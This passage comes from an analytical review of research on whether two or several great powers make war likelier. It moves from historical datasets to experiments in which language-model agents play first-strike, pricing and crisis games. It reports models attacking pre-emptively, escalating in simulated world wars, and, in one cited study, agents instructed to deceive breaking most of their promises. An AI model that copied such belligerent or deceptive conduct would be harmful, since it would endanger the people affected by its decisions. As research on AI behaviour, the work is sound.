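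A curve of this shape could explain why earlier studies disagreed, since concentration would appear to cause war in data from the rising side and to prevent it in data from the falling side. But the curve does not neatly explain the difference between the centuries, because the twentieth century covers a wide stretch of it. Concentration was lowest around 1900 and just before the Second World War, and high after 1945. Mansfield also counted how often wars began, while Singer and his colleagues measured how much fighting there was.

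Bueno de Mesquita and Lalman (1988), in *Empirical Support for Systemic and Dyadic Explanations of International Conflict*, studied European crises from 1816 to 1965, combining estimates of what each government stood to gain with measures of the international system. They found that governments' incentives helped to predict war, but the distribution of power, the number of poles and the tightness of the poles did not.

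This is evidence against a large effect but not against a modest one. When the two authors organized their data by year, wars between major powers began in only six of 140 years. That was too few to estimate their fullest model, which had more explanatory factors than there were outbreaks.

### Frequent wars and large wars

A count of wars doesn't show how deadly they were. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (2025) illustrates this with ten wars that kill 5,000 people each, which together cause a tenth as many deaths as one war that kills 500,000. It also notes that researchers know far more about how wars begin and end than about why some grow so large. Studies of polarity can reach opposite results depending on whether they count wars or measure their size.

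Michael Haas's *International Subsystems* compared 21 subsystems in Europe, Asia and Hawaii, each a group of states in one region during one era. Haas took wars from the lists of Richardson and the political scientist Quincy Wright, and concluded that bipolarity brings "fewer but longer wars".

Haas's *International Subsystems* sorted characteristics of the subsystems into groups that tended to rise and fall together, and multipolarity, the number of member states and the frequency of war fell into the same group. The additional wars in multipolar subsystems may therefore have come from the additional states, regardless of how many were great powers.

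Wayman found nearly the opposite pattern for 1815 to 1965. He assessed the system about every five years and measured the wars involving major powers in the five years that followed. By his test, the system was multipolar 34 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of the wars began then. Wars broke out about 28 per cent less often per year in multipolar periods than in bipolar ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The difference in the size of wars was much clearer. Three-quarters of the wars in multipolar periods were large, while three-quarters of those in bipolar periods were small.

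The large wars included both world wars, and the total was small. Singer and Melvin Small listed thirty wars involving a major power in this period. If Wayman used that list, 27 per cent of it is eight wars, six of which were large. Wayman reports that the relationship weakens but does not disappear with other dividing lines between large and small wars or between bipolar and multipolar.

Wayman's result also probably does not test what Waltz meant by bipolarity. Waltz regarded only the years after 1945 as bipolar, about twenty of the 150 years Wayman studied, but Wayman's measure classifies about a hundred as bipolar. Most of those hundred years therefore fall in periods that Waltz called multipolar. The finding that wars stay smaller under bipolarity is better evidence about systems in which two of several powers are well ahead of the rest than about systems with only two great powers.

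Wayman thinks Haas reached a different conclusion partly because Haas sorted whole eras into "bipolar" and "multipolar" by impression, without making clear whether the labels referred to power or to alliances. More recent evidence on how long wars last supports Wayman. *The Magnitude of Warfare Revisited* (Nilsson, 2021) compared five measures of polarity with the duration of wars between states from 1816 to 1992 and found initial support for the view that wars last longer when there are more poles. The study includes only wars that broke out, so it can't show how often wars begin.

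Multipolarity has a worse record when the data go further back. Thompson (1986), in *Polarity, the Long Cycle, and Global Power Warfare*, classified each year from 1494 to 1983 by polarity and measured the warfare between global powers. Warfare was lowest in years when one power dominated or nearly did, slightly higher in bipolar years and much higher in multipolar years. But when Thompson divided the five centuries into shorter periods, some bipolar periods had as much warfare as multipolar ones. This agrees with Hopf's findings on sixteenth-century Europe.

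From its reading of the literature, the Stimson Center accepts that more wars occur under multipolarity but expects these to be mainly civil wars and small conflicts. It suggests that the United States may prefer this to a higher risk of great-power war. This conflicts with the results of Wayman and Thompson, who both found that multipolar periods had the worst wars among the strongest states.

### Alliance blocs in two centuries

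Wars tended to follow the loosening of alliance blocs in the nineteenth century and their tightening in the twentieth. Wayman's index of alliance blocs rises as the blocs loosen, and the correlation between its change over five years and the amount of war in the next five was 0.31 in the nineteenth century and −0.48 in the twentieth.

Wayman suggests that hostility may explain the nineteenth-century result. A government that expected trouble might leave its bloc to keep its options open, and the same hostility might then lead to war. In that case, loose alliances would precede wars without causing them. He could not test this because he had no measure of hostility.

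The index itself may be part of the explanation. It falls when two hostile blocs form, as they had by 1913, but also when all the great powers join one alliance, as they did around 1820, when they were managing Europe together after Napoleon's defeat. A low score can therefore reflect either confrontation or cooperation. With only about seventeen readings in a century, even one like that of 1820 can affect a correlation.

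In *Systemic Polarization and the Occurrence and Duration of War*, Bueno de Mesquita (1978) also found that the two centuries differed. He argued that leaders become uncertain because the structure of the system changes, rather than because it has a particular number of poles. His data did not support the usual hypotheses about polarity, but in the twentieth century both the outbreak and the length of wars were closely linked to the tightening of blocs.

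Bueno de Mesquita and Wayman disagreed about the number of blocs. In a 1975 study, Bueno de Mesquita had found that a larger number of clusters of allied states was associated with more war in the twentieth century. He counted clusters among all states, whereas Wayman looked only at the major powers. In 1960 one cluster consisted of Finland and Mongolia. Adding it to the ten others raised the number of pairs of clusters from 45 to 55, as adding NATO would have done. The 1950s were among the four most multipolar decades by Bueno de Mesquita's count, but had the tightest blocs since the Napoleonic Wars by Wayman's.

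Wayman's approach seems better suited to wars between great powers, because a pact between Finland and Mongolia could hardly have affected whether the superpowers fought. The disagreement extends to other measures. Wayman compared his index with eight published measures of alliance blocs and found that some were unrelated and a few moved in opposite directions.

Evidence from the second half of the twentieth century is mixed. *Kantian Fractionalization Predicts the Conflict Propensity of the International System* (Cranmer, Menninga and Mucha, 2014) studied new violent disputes between states, ranging from skirmishes to full wars, from 1949 to 2000. It used an alliance index very similar to Wayman's. In its model of the number of disputes, a rise in the index from 0.4 to 0.8 was associated with about a quarter fewer disputes, as Deutsch and Singer would expect.

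The effect shrank to about 6 per cent, too little to distinguish from zero, once Cranmer and colleagues accounted for how sharply trade, shared membership of international organizations and democracy divided the world into separate communities. These divisions predicted disputes better than alliances did. Alliance blocs may therefore matter less in themselves than as a sign that states in different blocs have few other ties.

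### Wayman's reconciliation

Wayman argued that Waltz could be right about power and Deutsch and Singer about alignments. Waltz's argument about dependence on allies implies that wars stay small when two states can defend themselves alone, while Deutsch and Singer's argument about cross-cutting ties implies more war when there are two hostile camps. The safest combination would be two dominant powers with loose alignments around them, as in the early 1970s, and the most dangerous would be several powers in two tight blocs, as in 1914.

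This removes much of the apparent contradiction, but the evidence for it is weaker than the logic. The link between blocs and war appears in the twentieth century but not in the nineteenth. States that expect a war also look for allies, so tight blocs may result from the danger of war rather than cause it. Wayman acknowledges both problems, and each of his correlations explains less than half of the variation in the amount of war.

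His test of blocs also used nation-months of war, which combine the number of wars with their size, so it cannot show that blocs make wars more frequent without changing their size. Other evidence suggests that alliances affect size. *Alliances as a necessary condition of multiparty wars* (2016) examined wars from 1816 to 2007 and found that they almost never spread beyond two states unless some of the states had alliances. This pattern was stronger for larger wars.

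Wayman leaves open the dispute between Waltz and Deutsch and Singer over divided attention, which his two indices do not measure.

### Disputes with more than two participants

Other studies look at individual disputes instead of whole periods. The Correlates of War project records militarized disputes, episodes in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. Gallop reports that 15 per cent of disputes with more than two participants became wars, compared with 2 per cent of disputes between two states. About 10 per cent of disputes with exactly three participants became wars.

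These figures may overstate how much harder a third party makes peace, because states do not join disputes at random. A serious dispute threatens more interests, lasts longer and gives allies more reason to join, and it would also be more likely to end in war if nobody joined. The next table shows an invented set of 1,000 disputes in which additional participants have no effect on the likelihood of war. One hundred disputes are serious, and 20 per cent of these become wars. The other 900 are minor, and 1 per cent of these become wars. Other states join half of the serious disputes but only 2 per cent of the minor ones.

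| Participants | Serious disputes | Minor disputes | Expected wars | Share that become wars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 50 | 882 | 18.8 | 2% |
| More than two | 50 | 18 | 10.2 | 15% |

The result matches the actual percentages, even though nobody in the example made war more likely by joining. The real figures could come from this kind of selection, from the effect of extra participants, or from both.

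Participant counts can also mislead because states may join a dispute after war has begun. If two states go to war and ten others then join them, the final record shows a dispute with twelve participants that became a war, although only two were involved when the war began. In *Multiparty Disputes and the Probability of War, 1816–1992*, Petersen, Vasquez and Wang (2004) counted only the states involved before war broke out and still found that disputes with more participants were more likely to become wars.

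Petersen and colleagues also found that disputes over territory were more likely to escalate, but that this did not explain the effect of additional participants. Because territory is one of the things that make a dispute serious, their result reduces the selection problem. Some of the problem remains, because territorial disputes can differ greatly in how much is at stake, and allies may join the more dangerous ones before fighting starts.

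The data also omit disputes that governments never started because they feared who would join, which is the kind of deterrence Ruggiero models.

Even a reliable estimate would not settle the argument about polarity, because it would only show what happens when more states take part in a particular dispute. The number of states in a dispute can be large or small in any system. The Korean War drew in more than a dozen countries during the most bipolar years of the Cold War. In 1870 Europe had five great powers, but only Prussia and France fought in the Franco-Prussian War.

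### Which wars and which powers count

Researchers do not agree on a list of wars. *The Distribution of Wars over Time* (Mansfield 1988) compared five widely used lists and found that they correlate poorly from year to year, partly because they divide up the same events differently. For 1866, Bueno de Mesquita recorded separate conflicts between Prussia and eight other states, while other lists have one or two wars.

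The choice of list made little difference to many of Mansfield's tests, but the dates assigned to periods of dominance by one power mattered more. *The Polarity of the System and International Stability* (Levy 1985) dates these periods to 1556–88, 1659–1713 and 1797–1815. The last two include most of the wars of Louis XIV and Napoleon. Gilpin instead chose British leadership from 1815 to 1914 and American leadership from 1945 to about 1980, periods with few wars between great powers. Dominance is therefore likely to appear dangerous with Levy's dates and safe with Gilpin's.

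Levy and Thompson describe different kinds of dominant power. France under Napoleon was trying to conquer its neighbours, whereas Britain after 1815 had the strongest navy and economy but no army that could conquer Europe. Thompson's finding that warfare was rarest under a single dominant power comes from a theory of global leadership based on the British kind, so Levy's cases do not directly contradict it.

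Disagreements about which states count as great powers also affect recent cases. Both the Correlates of War list and Levy's earlier list include China from 1949, and Chinese troops fought American troops in Korea from 1950 to 1953. By those lists, the bipolar period had a great-power war within its first five years. Those who say it had none must either consider China too weak to count or treat the fighting as an exception.

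The records of smaller disputes are also flawed. In *Heterogeneity in the Militarized Interstate Disputes (MIDs), 1816-2001*, Gibler and Little point out that the data combine clashes between states with cases in which a government protested because another state had acted against its private citizens. They argue that this mixture biases most analyses of conflict. If the protest cases mostly involve two states and rarely lead to war, they make two-party disputes look safer than military confrontations between two states are.

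Growth in the number of countries creates a similar problem for studies of the whole system. Between 1949 and 2000 the number of states rose from 72 to 191, and the pairs of states that could fight rose from 2,556 to 18,145. If the number of disputes had doubled over that period, the rate per pair would still have fallen by more than 70 per cent. Cranmer and colleagues used rates rather than counts for this reason.

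### One bipolar period, with nuclear weapons

The greatest weakness of the historical evidence is that the only modern bipolar period began in the same year as the nuclear age. To separate the effects of bipolarity from those of nuclear weapons, researchers need cases of one without the other. The next table shows how few there are.

| Great powers | Without nuclear weapons | With nuclear weapons |
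|---|---|---|
| One | None in modern times | From 1991 to a disputed date |
| Two | Only disputed or distant cases | 1945–1991, and today on some counts |
| Several | Most of European history before 1945 | Only today, on some counts |

The cases of two powers without nuclear weapons include Copeland's ancient and sixteenth-century pairs. The Stimson Center adds the eighteenth-century rivalry between Britain and France, though Austria, Prussia and Russia were also great powers for much of that time. Systems of exactly three powers are rarer still. *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd* relies on premodern cases because it finds no modern example, although Schweller classified the world on the eve of the Second World War as tripolar, with Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States as the poles.

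Adding more years from before 1945 makes the estimate for multipolar systems more precise but does not separate the effect of bipolarity from that of nuclear weapons. The first years of the Cold War do not help much either, because bipolarity without nuclear weapons on both sides lasted only about four years. The Soviet Union tested its first nuclear weapon in 1949.

The absence of war between major powers during the Cold War could also have been luck. Suppose such wars begin in six years out of every 140, as in Bueno de Mesquita and Lalman's data, and each year is independent of the others. A period of 46 years without one, about the length of the Cold War, would occur by chance about 13 per cent of the time. A period of 80 years without one would occur about 3 per cent of the time.

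If Korea is left out, the great powers have not fought each other for about eighty years. More than a third of those years came after bipolarity ended, so the record is better evidence that something changed around 1945 than that bipolarity kept the peace. Nuclear weapons fit this timing, but so do the memory of the Second World War and the American alliances that outlived the Cold War. Levy also notes that warfare in the later twentieth century moved from Europe to other regions, from major to minor powers and from wars between states to wars within them, a shift with many possible causes.

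The history of the two superpowers weakens the case for bipolarity slightly further. The United States and Russia had also not fought a war with each other in the century and a half before 1945, when there were several great powers and no nuclear weapons. They were not each other's main rivals for most of that time, so peace was easier to keep. But their peace after 1945 continued the earlier pattern, so there is no change in their behaviour for bipolarity to explain.

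The end of the Cold War allows a better comparison, because the number of great powers changed while nuclear weapons remained. In *Unipolarity and the increasing frequency of US military intervention*, Hägerdal, Kushi and Toft (2025) found that American military interventions became significantly more frequent after 1990, even after accounting for the effect of earlier interventions. This supports Monteiro's claim that a single superpower fights more. The researchers caution that the increase applies to the superpower and may not extend to the whole system, which is close to Wohlforth's objection to Monteiro.

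There is no comparable test for a nuclear world with several great powers, which is the case that matters most for current forecasts. If Waltz is right that nuclear-armed states will hardly ever fight a major war, the wars of 1914 and 1939 are a poor guide to such a world, even if the older data strongly link multipolarity with large wars.

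## An experiment with language models: two agents against three

No two historical systems differ only in the number of great powers, but an experiment can come close to isolating that difference. Chupilkin's first-strike game for language models has the same moves and the same stopping rule with two agents as with three. The war rate was 65 per cent with two agents and 81.3 per cent with three. Part of that 16-point gap comes from having one more possible attacker, and the results for each model can be used to estimate how much.

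### Rules and versions

Each game ends with the first attack or after ten periods, but the prompt describes the number of periods as unknown. An agent never sees another agent's reasons, but if the game continues, it can infer that nobody has attacked. The prompt ranks the outcomes without assigning them numbers, because Chupilkin did not want the results to depend on an arbitrary scale.

The payoffs are ranked but have no numbers, so an agent can read the ranking in two ways. If it collects a payoff in every period, a long peace can be worth more than one successful attack. If the ranking applies only to how the game ends, attacking is better whatever the other agent does. The models gave both readings in their explanations. Sonnet described attacking as giving up "an ongoing stream of second-best outcomes", while a GPT-5 agent wrote that attack "strictly dominates" doing nothing. Some of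 the difference between models may therefore come from how they read the payoffs rather than how far they trusted the other agents.

Chupilkin changed one feature of the two-agent game at a time. One version adds a third agent. In another, the two agents know that the game will last exactly ten periods. Every version has that limit, so this changes only what the agents know. In the last version, two agents can add non-binding messages to a public log, which both can read in later periods.

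Four models played each version 20 times, for a total of 320 games. The models were GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini from OpenAI, Sonnet from Anthropic, and Gemini from Google. All the agents in a game ran on the same model.

With three agents, the top-ranked outcome became attacking while both others do nothing, and the worst became doing nothing while at least one other attacks. Chupilkin's description does not specify how an agent should rank joining one rival in an attack on the other. This could matter, because the better the payoff for joint attackers, the more confident an agent must be that the others will hold back before it does the same.

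### War rates by model

| Model | Two agents | Three agents | Two agents, known end | Two agents, messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Gemini | 90% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 95% | 100% | 30% |
| Sonnet | 0% | 30% | 100% | 0% |
| All games | 65% | 81.3% | 100% | 42.5% |

War was more common with three agents than with two for every model. The increase was one game in 20 for GPT-5, two for Gemini, where there was little room for an increase, four for GPT-5 Mini and six for Sonnet. Only Sonnet's increase, from no wars to six, is hard to attribute to chance when taken alone. If the number of agents made no difference, a split that uneven would occur about one time in fifty.

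Chupilkin also fitted a regression that allows for some models being more belligerent than others. The third agent raised the estimated probability of war by 16.3 percentage points, with a standard error of 4.7, so the effect probably lies between about 7 and 26 points. Because every model played the same number of games in each version, this estimate equals the difference between the two averages, and the regression adds only the margin of error.

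That margin applies to further games with the same four models, whose individual increases ranged from 5 to 30 points. If the four are treated as a small sample of all the models that might play, the results are compatible with anything from no effect to an effect of about 34 points. However, the result does not depend on any one of the four. Leaving out each model in turn gives a gap of 12 to 20 points, and the gap is smallest without Sonnet.

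### What one more possible attacker explains

Chupilkin attributes the increase to the difficulty of trusting more than one other agent. To see how much is left for trust to explain, suppose that each agent attacks independently, and with the same probability however many rivals it has. Peace then requires three agents to hold back instead of two, so if the war rate with two is *w*, the rate with three should be

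1 − (1 − *w*)¹·⁵.

Chupilkin does not make this calculation. Assuming that the agents chose independently is reasonable here, because nearly all the wars began in period 1, when the agents had received the same rules and no information about one another. The two-agent games also fit this assumption well, since both agents attacked in 27 of the 52 wars and independent choices would produce about 26 such wars.

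| Model | Attack rate implied by two-agent games | War rate with two agents | Expected with three at the same attack rate | Actual rate with three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78% | 95% | 99% | 100% |
| Gemini | 68% | 90% | 97% | 100% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 50% | 75% | 88% | 95% |
| Sonnet | 0% | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| Average | 49% | 65% | 71% | 81% |

Even if the agents' behaviour had not changed, the extra attacker would have raised the overall war rate to about 71 per cent. That accounts for about 6 points of the 16-point increase. Of the remaining 10 or so, 7.5 come from six of Sonnet's 20 games.

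The calculation has to treat each model separately because the overall rate of 65 per cent combines three models that usually fought and one that never did, and a third agent that never attacks adds no risk. Applying the formula to the overall rate would give 79 per cent with three agents, which is too high and would leave almost no gap between the predicted and observed rates.

Sonnet's rate of zero is also an estimate. If its true war rate with two agents were 10 per cent, there would still be about a one in eight chance of 20 peaceful games in a row. Three such agents would go to war in about 15 per cent of games, or three in 20, so adding a third agent could account for half of Sonnet's six wars without any change in behaviour.

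### How often individual agents attacked

When models almost always fight, the war rate has little room to rise, so the number of attackers is more informative. At least two agents attacked in 78.5 per cent of three-agent wars, compared with 51.9 per cent of two-agent wars. Chupilkin concludes from this difference that multipolarity makes broad escalation more likely, but most of the difference is also arithmetic, because three agents provide more ways for at least two to attack. Applying the attack rates from the two-agent games to three agents gives a figure of about 75 per cent.

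The wars in which everyone attacked are harder to explain this way. Of the 65 three-agent wars, 14 had one attacker, 18 had two and 33 had three. If attack rates had not changed, all three agents would have attacked in only about 18 games.

In the two-agent games, 79 of the 160 agents (49 per cent) eventually attacked, compared with 149 of 240 (62 per cent) in the three-agent games. Individual agents were more likely to attack when they had two rivals, which fits the argument that an agent with two rivals must trust each of them more before it will refrain from attacking.

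Sonnet does not account for all of this rise. Its six wars had between 6 and 18 attackers in total, which leaves 131 to 143 attacks by the other models. Their agents' attack rate therefore rose from 66 per cent to between 73 and 79 per cent. Chance could easily explain a rise to 73 per cent, but probably not one to 79 per cent.

All the agents in a game ran on the same model, so the experiment did not test the effect of adding an agent that runs on a different one. The differences between models suggest that the added agent's model could matter more than the number of agents. If each model kept its attack rate from the two-agent games, adding a GPT-5 agent to a pair of Sonnet agents would raise the chance of war from about zero to 78 per cent. Adding a Sonnet agent to a pair of GPT-5 agents would leave it at 95 per cent.

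### When the wars began

The next table counts the games in each version by the period in which war began.

| War began in | Two agents | Three agents | Two agents, known end | Two agents, messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period 1 | 51 | 59 | 60 | 33 |
| Period 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Periods 3–9 | 0 | 4 | 18 | 0 |
| Period 10 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| No war | 28 | 15 | 0 | 46 |

Most wars started before the agents had any experience of one another. The experiment therefore mainly compares the opening moves of two agents with those of three, and provides little evidence about whether trust grows or decays over time.

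Sonnet may be the exception, since all six of its three-agent wars may have begun after period 1. The 59 three-agent wars that began in period 1 equal the total for GPT-5, Gemini and GPT-5 Mini. In the games with a known end, the 60 wars that began in period 1 again equal the total for those three models, and the remaining 20 equal Sonnet's total. These matches don't prove that Sonnet's wars all came later, because one of the other models started a war in period 2 of a baseline game. Chupilkin plans to release the data, which would settle the question.

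If Sonnet's wars did come later, the third agent had two different effects. It made the more aggressive models somewhat quicker to attack at the start, and it led Sonnet to attack partway through some games after initially holding back.

Fear of a second rival may not explain all of those breakdowns. Two of the six late wars began in period 10, and in a three-agent game a Sonnet agent described that period as a "natural focal point" for ending cooperation, although nobody had told it the game would stop there. Sonnet may have guessed that period 10 would be the last because it is a round number. But all 20 of its two-agent games reached period 10 and none ended in war, so such a guess alone cannot explain the breakdowns.

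Telling two agents that the game would last exactly ten periods had more than twice the effect of adding a third agent. War broke out in all 80 of these games, and the agents often explained their choices by reasoning backwards from the last period. If the 20 wars that began after period 1 were in games played by Sonnet, its agents kept the peace for nearly seven periods on average before one attacked. That would be closer to how people play such games than to strict backward induction.

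Cooperation also lasted for a time in a three-player game with a known end. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which language models decided for ten rounds whether to pay into a common fund. About 40 to 60 per cent of the agents contributed at first, and fewer did so as the game went on. This does not conflict with Chupilkin's result, because if each of three agents cooperates independently half the time, all three do so only one time in eight, and a first-strike game among them would usually end at once. The paper also tested pairs of models in a prisoner's dilemma, but that game had different rules as well as fewer players, so comparing the two games does not show the effect of adding a player.

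### The reasons the agents gave

Each agent had to explain its move before the result was known. Some agents justified attacking as the cautious choice. GPT-5 wrote in a baseline game that "attacking guarantees I avoid the worst payoff", and in a three-agent game that attacking would avoid its worst outcome "if any would attack". Sonnet began a baseline game by doing nothing, to signal cooperation and see whether a pattern of peace would form.

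Chupilkin sorted the explanations by recurring phrases. Precautionary or pre-emptive reasoning rose from 27.9 per cent of entries with two agents to 34.4 per cent with three, while reasoning about cooperation when the length of the game is unknown fell from 50.8 to 41.1 per cent. Chupilkin takes this as a sign that a third agent makes vulnerability more prominent in the agents' reasoning.

These percentages mainly describe the peaceful games, because each agent writes one entry per period. A two-agent game that stays peaceful produces 20 entries, while one with a war in period 1 produces two. The numbers of games and periods imply about 670 entries with two agents and 740 with three. Sonnet, the most peaceful model, wrote roughly 60 per cent of the entries with two agents and at least that share with three.

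The shift may also simply reflect the larger number of attacks. The percentages correspond to about 186 precautionary entries with two agents and 254 with three, an increase of 68, while decisions to attack rose by 70, from 79 to 149. If every attack came with a precautionary explanation, agents that did nothing gave such explanations no more often with three agents than with two. The entries would then provide little separate evidence of why more agents attacked.

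### Other games with more agents

Adding a third player had a different effect in a pricing game. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, had language models set prices for competing sellers. These sellers are tempted to undercut each other, much as the firms in the human market experiments were tempted to produce more. The researchers ran markets of each size ten times, for up to 1,000 rounds, and told the agents to value future profits.

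| Sellers | Average round in which stable high prices began | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 195 | 22% |
| 3 | 208 | 36% |
| 4 | 542 | 11% |
| 5 | Not within 1,000 | 3% |

Adding a third seller hardly delayed cooperation, and prices rose higher than with two. Cooperation suffered when the fourth and fifth sellers joined. In the first-strike game, by contrast, the trust required rises most when the third player joins.

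The difference probably depends on whether players can recover from a defection. A seller that loses customers to a rival can cut its own price in the next round. The sellers also had hundreds of rounds to settle on a price, and they spent a long time testing prices before they cooperated. In Chupilkin's game, the first attack is final. The pricing result is therefore a better guide to rivalries with many small, reversible provocations, such as trade disputes, than to a surprise attack that could decide a war.

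Keppo and colleagues also found that some differences between agents reduce cooperation. When one of two sellers cared only about immediate profit, prices settled about 10 per cent above the competitive level instead of 22 per cent. A difference in capability alone had little effect, as a larger and a smaller version of the same model kept prices 21 per cent above the competitive level. This supports the suspicion that the character of a third agent matters at least as much as its presence.

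*Be Careful Who You Trust* (Liu, Dalton and colleagues, 2026) describes a second case in which outcomes changed much more than choices. Groups of language models played a stag hunt in which a program secretly reversed some agents' moves. Groups of five, which needed three agents to cooperate, succeeded 97 per cent of the time when the program reversed one agent's moves and 12 per cent when it reversed four. Based on the moves the agents originally chose, success fell only to 78 per cent, so most of the drop came from the reversals themselves. The experiment also included groups of two and three, but every group of three or five had at least one reversed agent, so it does not show how group size affects agents when no moves are reversed.

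Most of the evidence suggests that larger groups cooperate less. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had three models write strategies for three games about shared resources, telling them to favour either the group or themselves. The study then simulated 512 users who tended to copy whoever was earning more. Groups of four got between 57 and 91 per cent of the way from the worst possible total payoff to the best, depending on the game, while groups of 64 got between 4 and 23 per cent of the way.

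Their explanation for two of the games is that a small group sometimes consists entirely of cooperative strategies, does very well and attracts imitators. A group of 64 is much less likely to be entirely cooperative. This mechanism requires many separate groups that can copy one another, so it has no obvious counterpart in a single system of great powers.

*CollabSim* (2026) describes behaviour closer to a first strike. In one task, agents chose between private investment and cooperation, and those in larger groups tended to converge on private investment so that others could not exploit them. In a trading task with no such temptation, larger groups found it harder to maintain a shared understanding of what they were doing.

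Some of the effect may be peculiar to language models. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (2026) compared language models with people in a guessing game in which players learn only how the group as a whole has done. Both did worse in larger groups, but the decline was often steeper for the models. Some people in the larger groups, but no language models, kept the same guess for a whole game, which left the other players with fewer changing guesses to adjust to.

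The effect of group size can also change direction. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) found that this effect was non-linear in a simple coordination game and differed between models. Results for two and three agents are therefore a poor basis for predicting what five would do, even in the same game.

### Would messages help three agents?

Messages reduced the war rate between two agents from 65 to 42.5 per cent. Chupilkin argues that the messages helped agents build shared expectations. GPT-5 agents, for example, proposed announcing any attack one round ahead, and Sonnet agents praised their growing record of cooperation.

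The timing of the wars suggests a different explanation, because most of the reduction happened before any message had arrived. Wars in period 1 fell from 51 to 33, and agents could not read each other's messages until period 2. Knowing that they could communicate may have made cooperation seem more likely to succeed, or the prompt's mention of communication may have suggested a more cooperative game. There were few later wars for messages to prevent, since 28 of the 29 baseline games with no war in period 1 stayed peaceful to the end without communication, compared with 46 of 47 such games with messages.

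Chupilkin did not test three agents that could exchange messages, so the experiment cannot show whether communication would offset the effect of the additional rival, as it largely did in human groups. Great powers can talk to one another, so a version with messages would be a better test of their behavior than the silent one.

Messages can help groups of more than two language models cooperate. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) had four different models play a stag hunt. Cooperation rose from zero to 96.7 per cent when each model could send a one-word message. But a promise of restraint is less credible under the prisoner's dilemma ranking than in a stag hunt, because a player gains by breaking it.

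Madmoun and Lahlou found that messages between agents had mixed results when there was more to gain from letting others contribute. In a ten-round game, four agents could pay into a common fund and punish one another. Messages raised contributions from 48 to 71 per cent but reduced average earnings by almost a third, because other agents exploited and punished those that signalled cooperation. When the fund paid a much higher return, messages led everyone to contribute and earnings rose slightly.

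A dishonest agent may also gain more from messages in a group. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, gave agents different hidden instructions, including one to deceive. In a repeated two-player dilemma where moves sometimes went wrong by accident, messages helped honest agents resume cooperation. After both had defected, agents with neutral instructions returned to cooperation 22 per cent of the time with messages and 9 per cent without. Deceptive agents broke 84 per cent of their promises to cooperate, but a partner could respond by refusing to cooperate.

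Tirapongprasert and colleagues then placed one deceptive agent among three benevolent ones in a game about maintaining a shared resource. Messages raised the deceiver's payoff from 3.76 to 7.13 per round and lowered each of the others' from 2.14 to 1.38. The benevolent agents could not withhold the resource from the deceiver without also harming one another, much as a third player made punishment harder to target in the human contest experiments. The two language-model games differed in both rules and number of players, so their results do not show how much of the contrast comes from group size.

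Three agents make more promises that can fail than two do, even if group size doesn't affect how reliable each promise is. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) tested nine models in three games and found that the rate at which agents broke public promises changed by less than nine percentage points between groups of three and groups of ten. If each agent promises restraint and keeps its word 80 per cent of the time, all the promises hold in 64 per cent of two-agent games but only 51 per cent of three-agent games.

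## Crisis simulations with AI agents playing states

Chupilkin's agents can only attack or do nothing. In other simulations, language models playing states can also form alliances, build up their forces, make threats and negotiate. But Chupilkin notes that researchers have seldom used controlled experiments with language models to test ideas such as polarity. The richer simulations vary the model, the starting crisis or the instructions but keep the number of states fixed, so they provide evidence about how a group of a given size behaves, not about the effect of adding a power.

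### Replaying the First World War

Hua, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *War and Peace (WarAgent)*, had language models simulate the two world wars and China's Warring States period, when seven states fought until one, Qin, conquered the rest. The First World War version has eight agents: Britain, France, Germany, Austria-Hungary, Russia, Serbia, the Ottoman Empire and the United States. Each agent receives a profile of its country's leadership, armed forces, resources, history, policies and public mood, then a description of a triggering event, such as the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand. In each round it can mobilize, declare war, send messages, or make and break alliances and treaties. Hua and colleagues disguised the countries' names and altered some facts so that the models would not simply repeat history.

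With GPT-4 playing every country, a world war broke out in all seven runs. In every run, Austria-Hungary went to war with Serbia and Russia, and Germany went to war with Russia. Germany and France went to war in five runs, but Germany and Britain in only one. The researchers scored each run by dividing the number of wars that occurred in both the simulation and history by the number that occurred in either. The average score was 55 per cent. A run with four of the five historical wars and two that never happened would score 4/7, or 57 per cent.

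The same eight countries did not always fight. Hua and colleagues also ran the simulation three times with each of three other openings.

| Triggering event | Runs with war |
|---|---|
| Assassination of the archduke | 7 of 7 |
| Austrian–Russian clash over the Dardanelles | 2 of 3 |
| Anglo-German naval incident | 1 of 3 |
| Nothing special happens | 0 of 3 |

Even when nothing unusual happened, the countries formed two blocs and mobilized. Hua and colleagues conclude that a major war was bound to break out eventually, because minor incidents are inevitable. Their results make this doubtful, since two of the three naval incidents ended peacefully. The outcome also depended on how the agents' instructions were worded. Agents told to be aggressive declared war in the first round, while agents told to be cautious kept the peace for all ten rounds.

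Another change bears more directly on polarity because it altered the distribution of power. The researchers cut the German army from 890,000 soldiers to 300,000 and tripled the French army to 2.7 million, with similar changes to the navies. Germany still entered the war in about the fourth round, and France was no more willing to fight. They ran this version only a few times. Theories of polarity assume that states watch one another's strength closely, so if agents hardly respond to a threefold change in the size of an army, they are poorly suited to testing how adding another strong state would affect the system.

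### Escalation and arming among eight nations

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, simulated eight fictional nations over fourteen days. Some wanted to change the world order and others to preserve it. Each day, an agent could send messages and take up to three other actions, ranging from disarmament to a nuclear attack. In each run, one language model played all eight nations, and a separate model described the consequences of their actions. The researchers tested five models, running each one ten times from a neutral start, ten times after an invasion and ten times after a cyberattack.

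The researchers assigned points to each action: −2 for de-escalation, 0 for maintaining the status quo, 4 for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violence and 60 for nuclear use. A nation's daily escalation score is its total points that day, and they averaged these scores across nations. The table shows results from the neutral start. GPT-4-Base is GPT-4 without the later training that makes models follow instructions and avoid harm.

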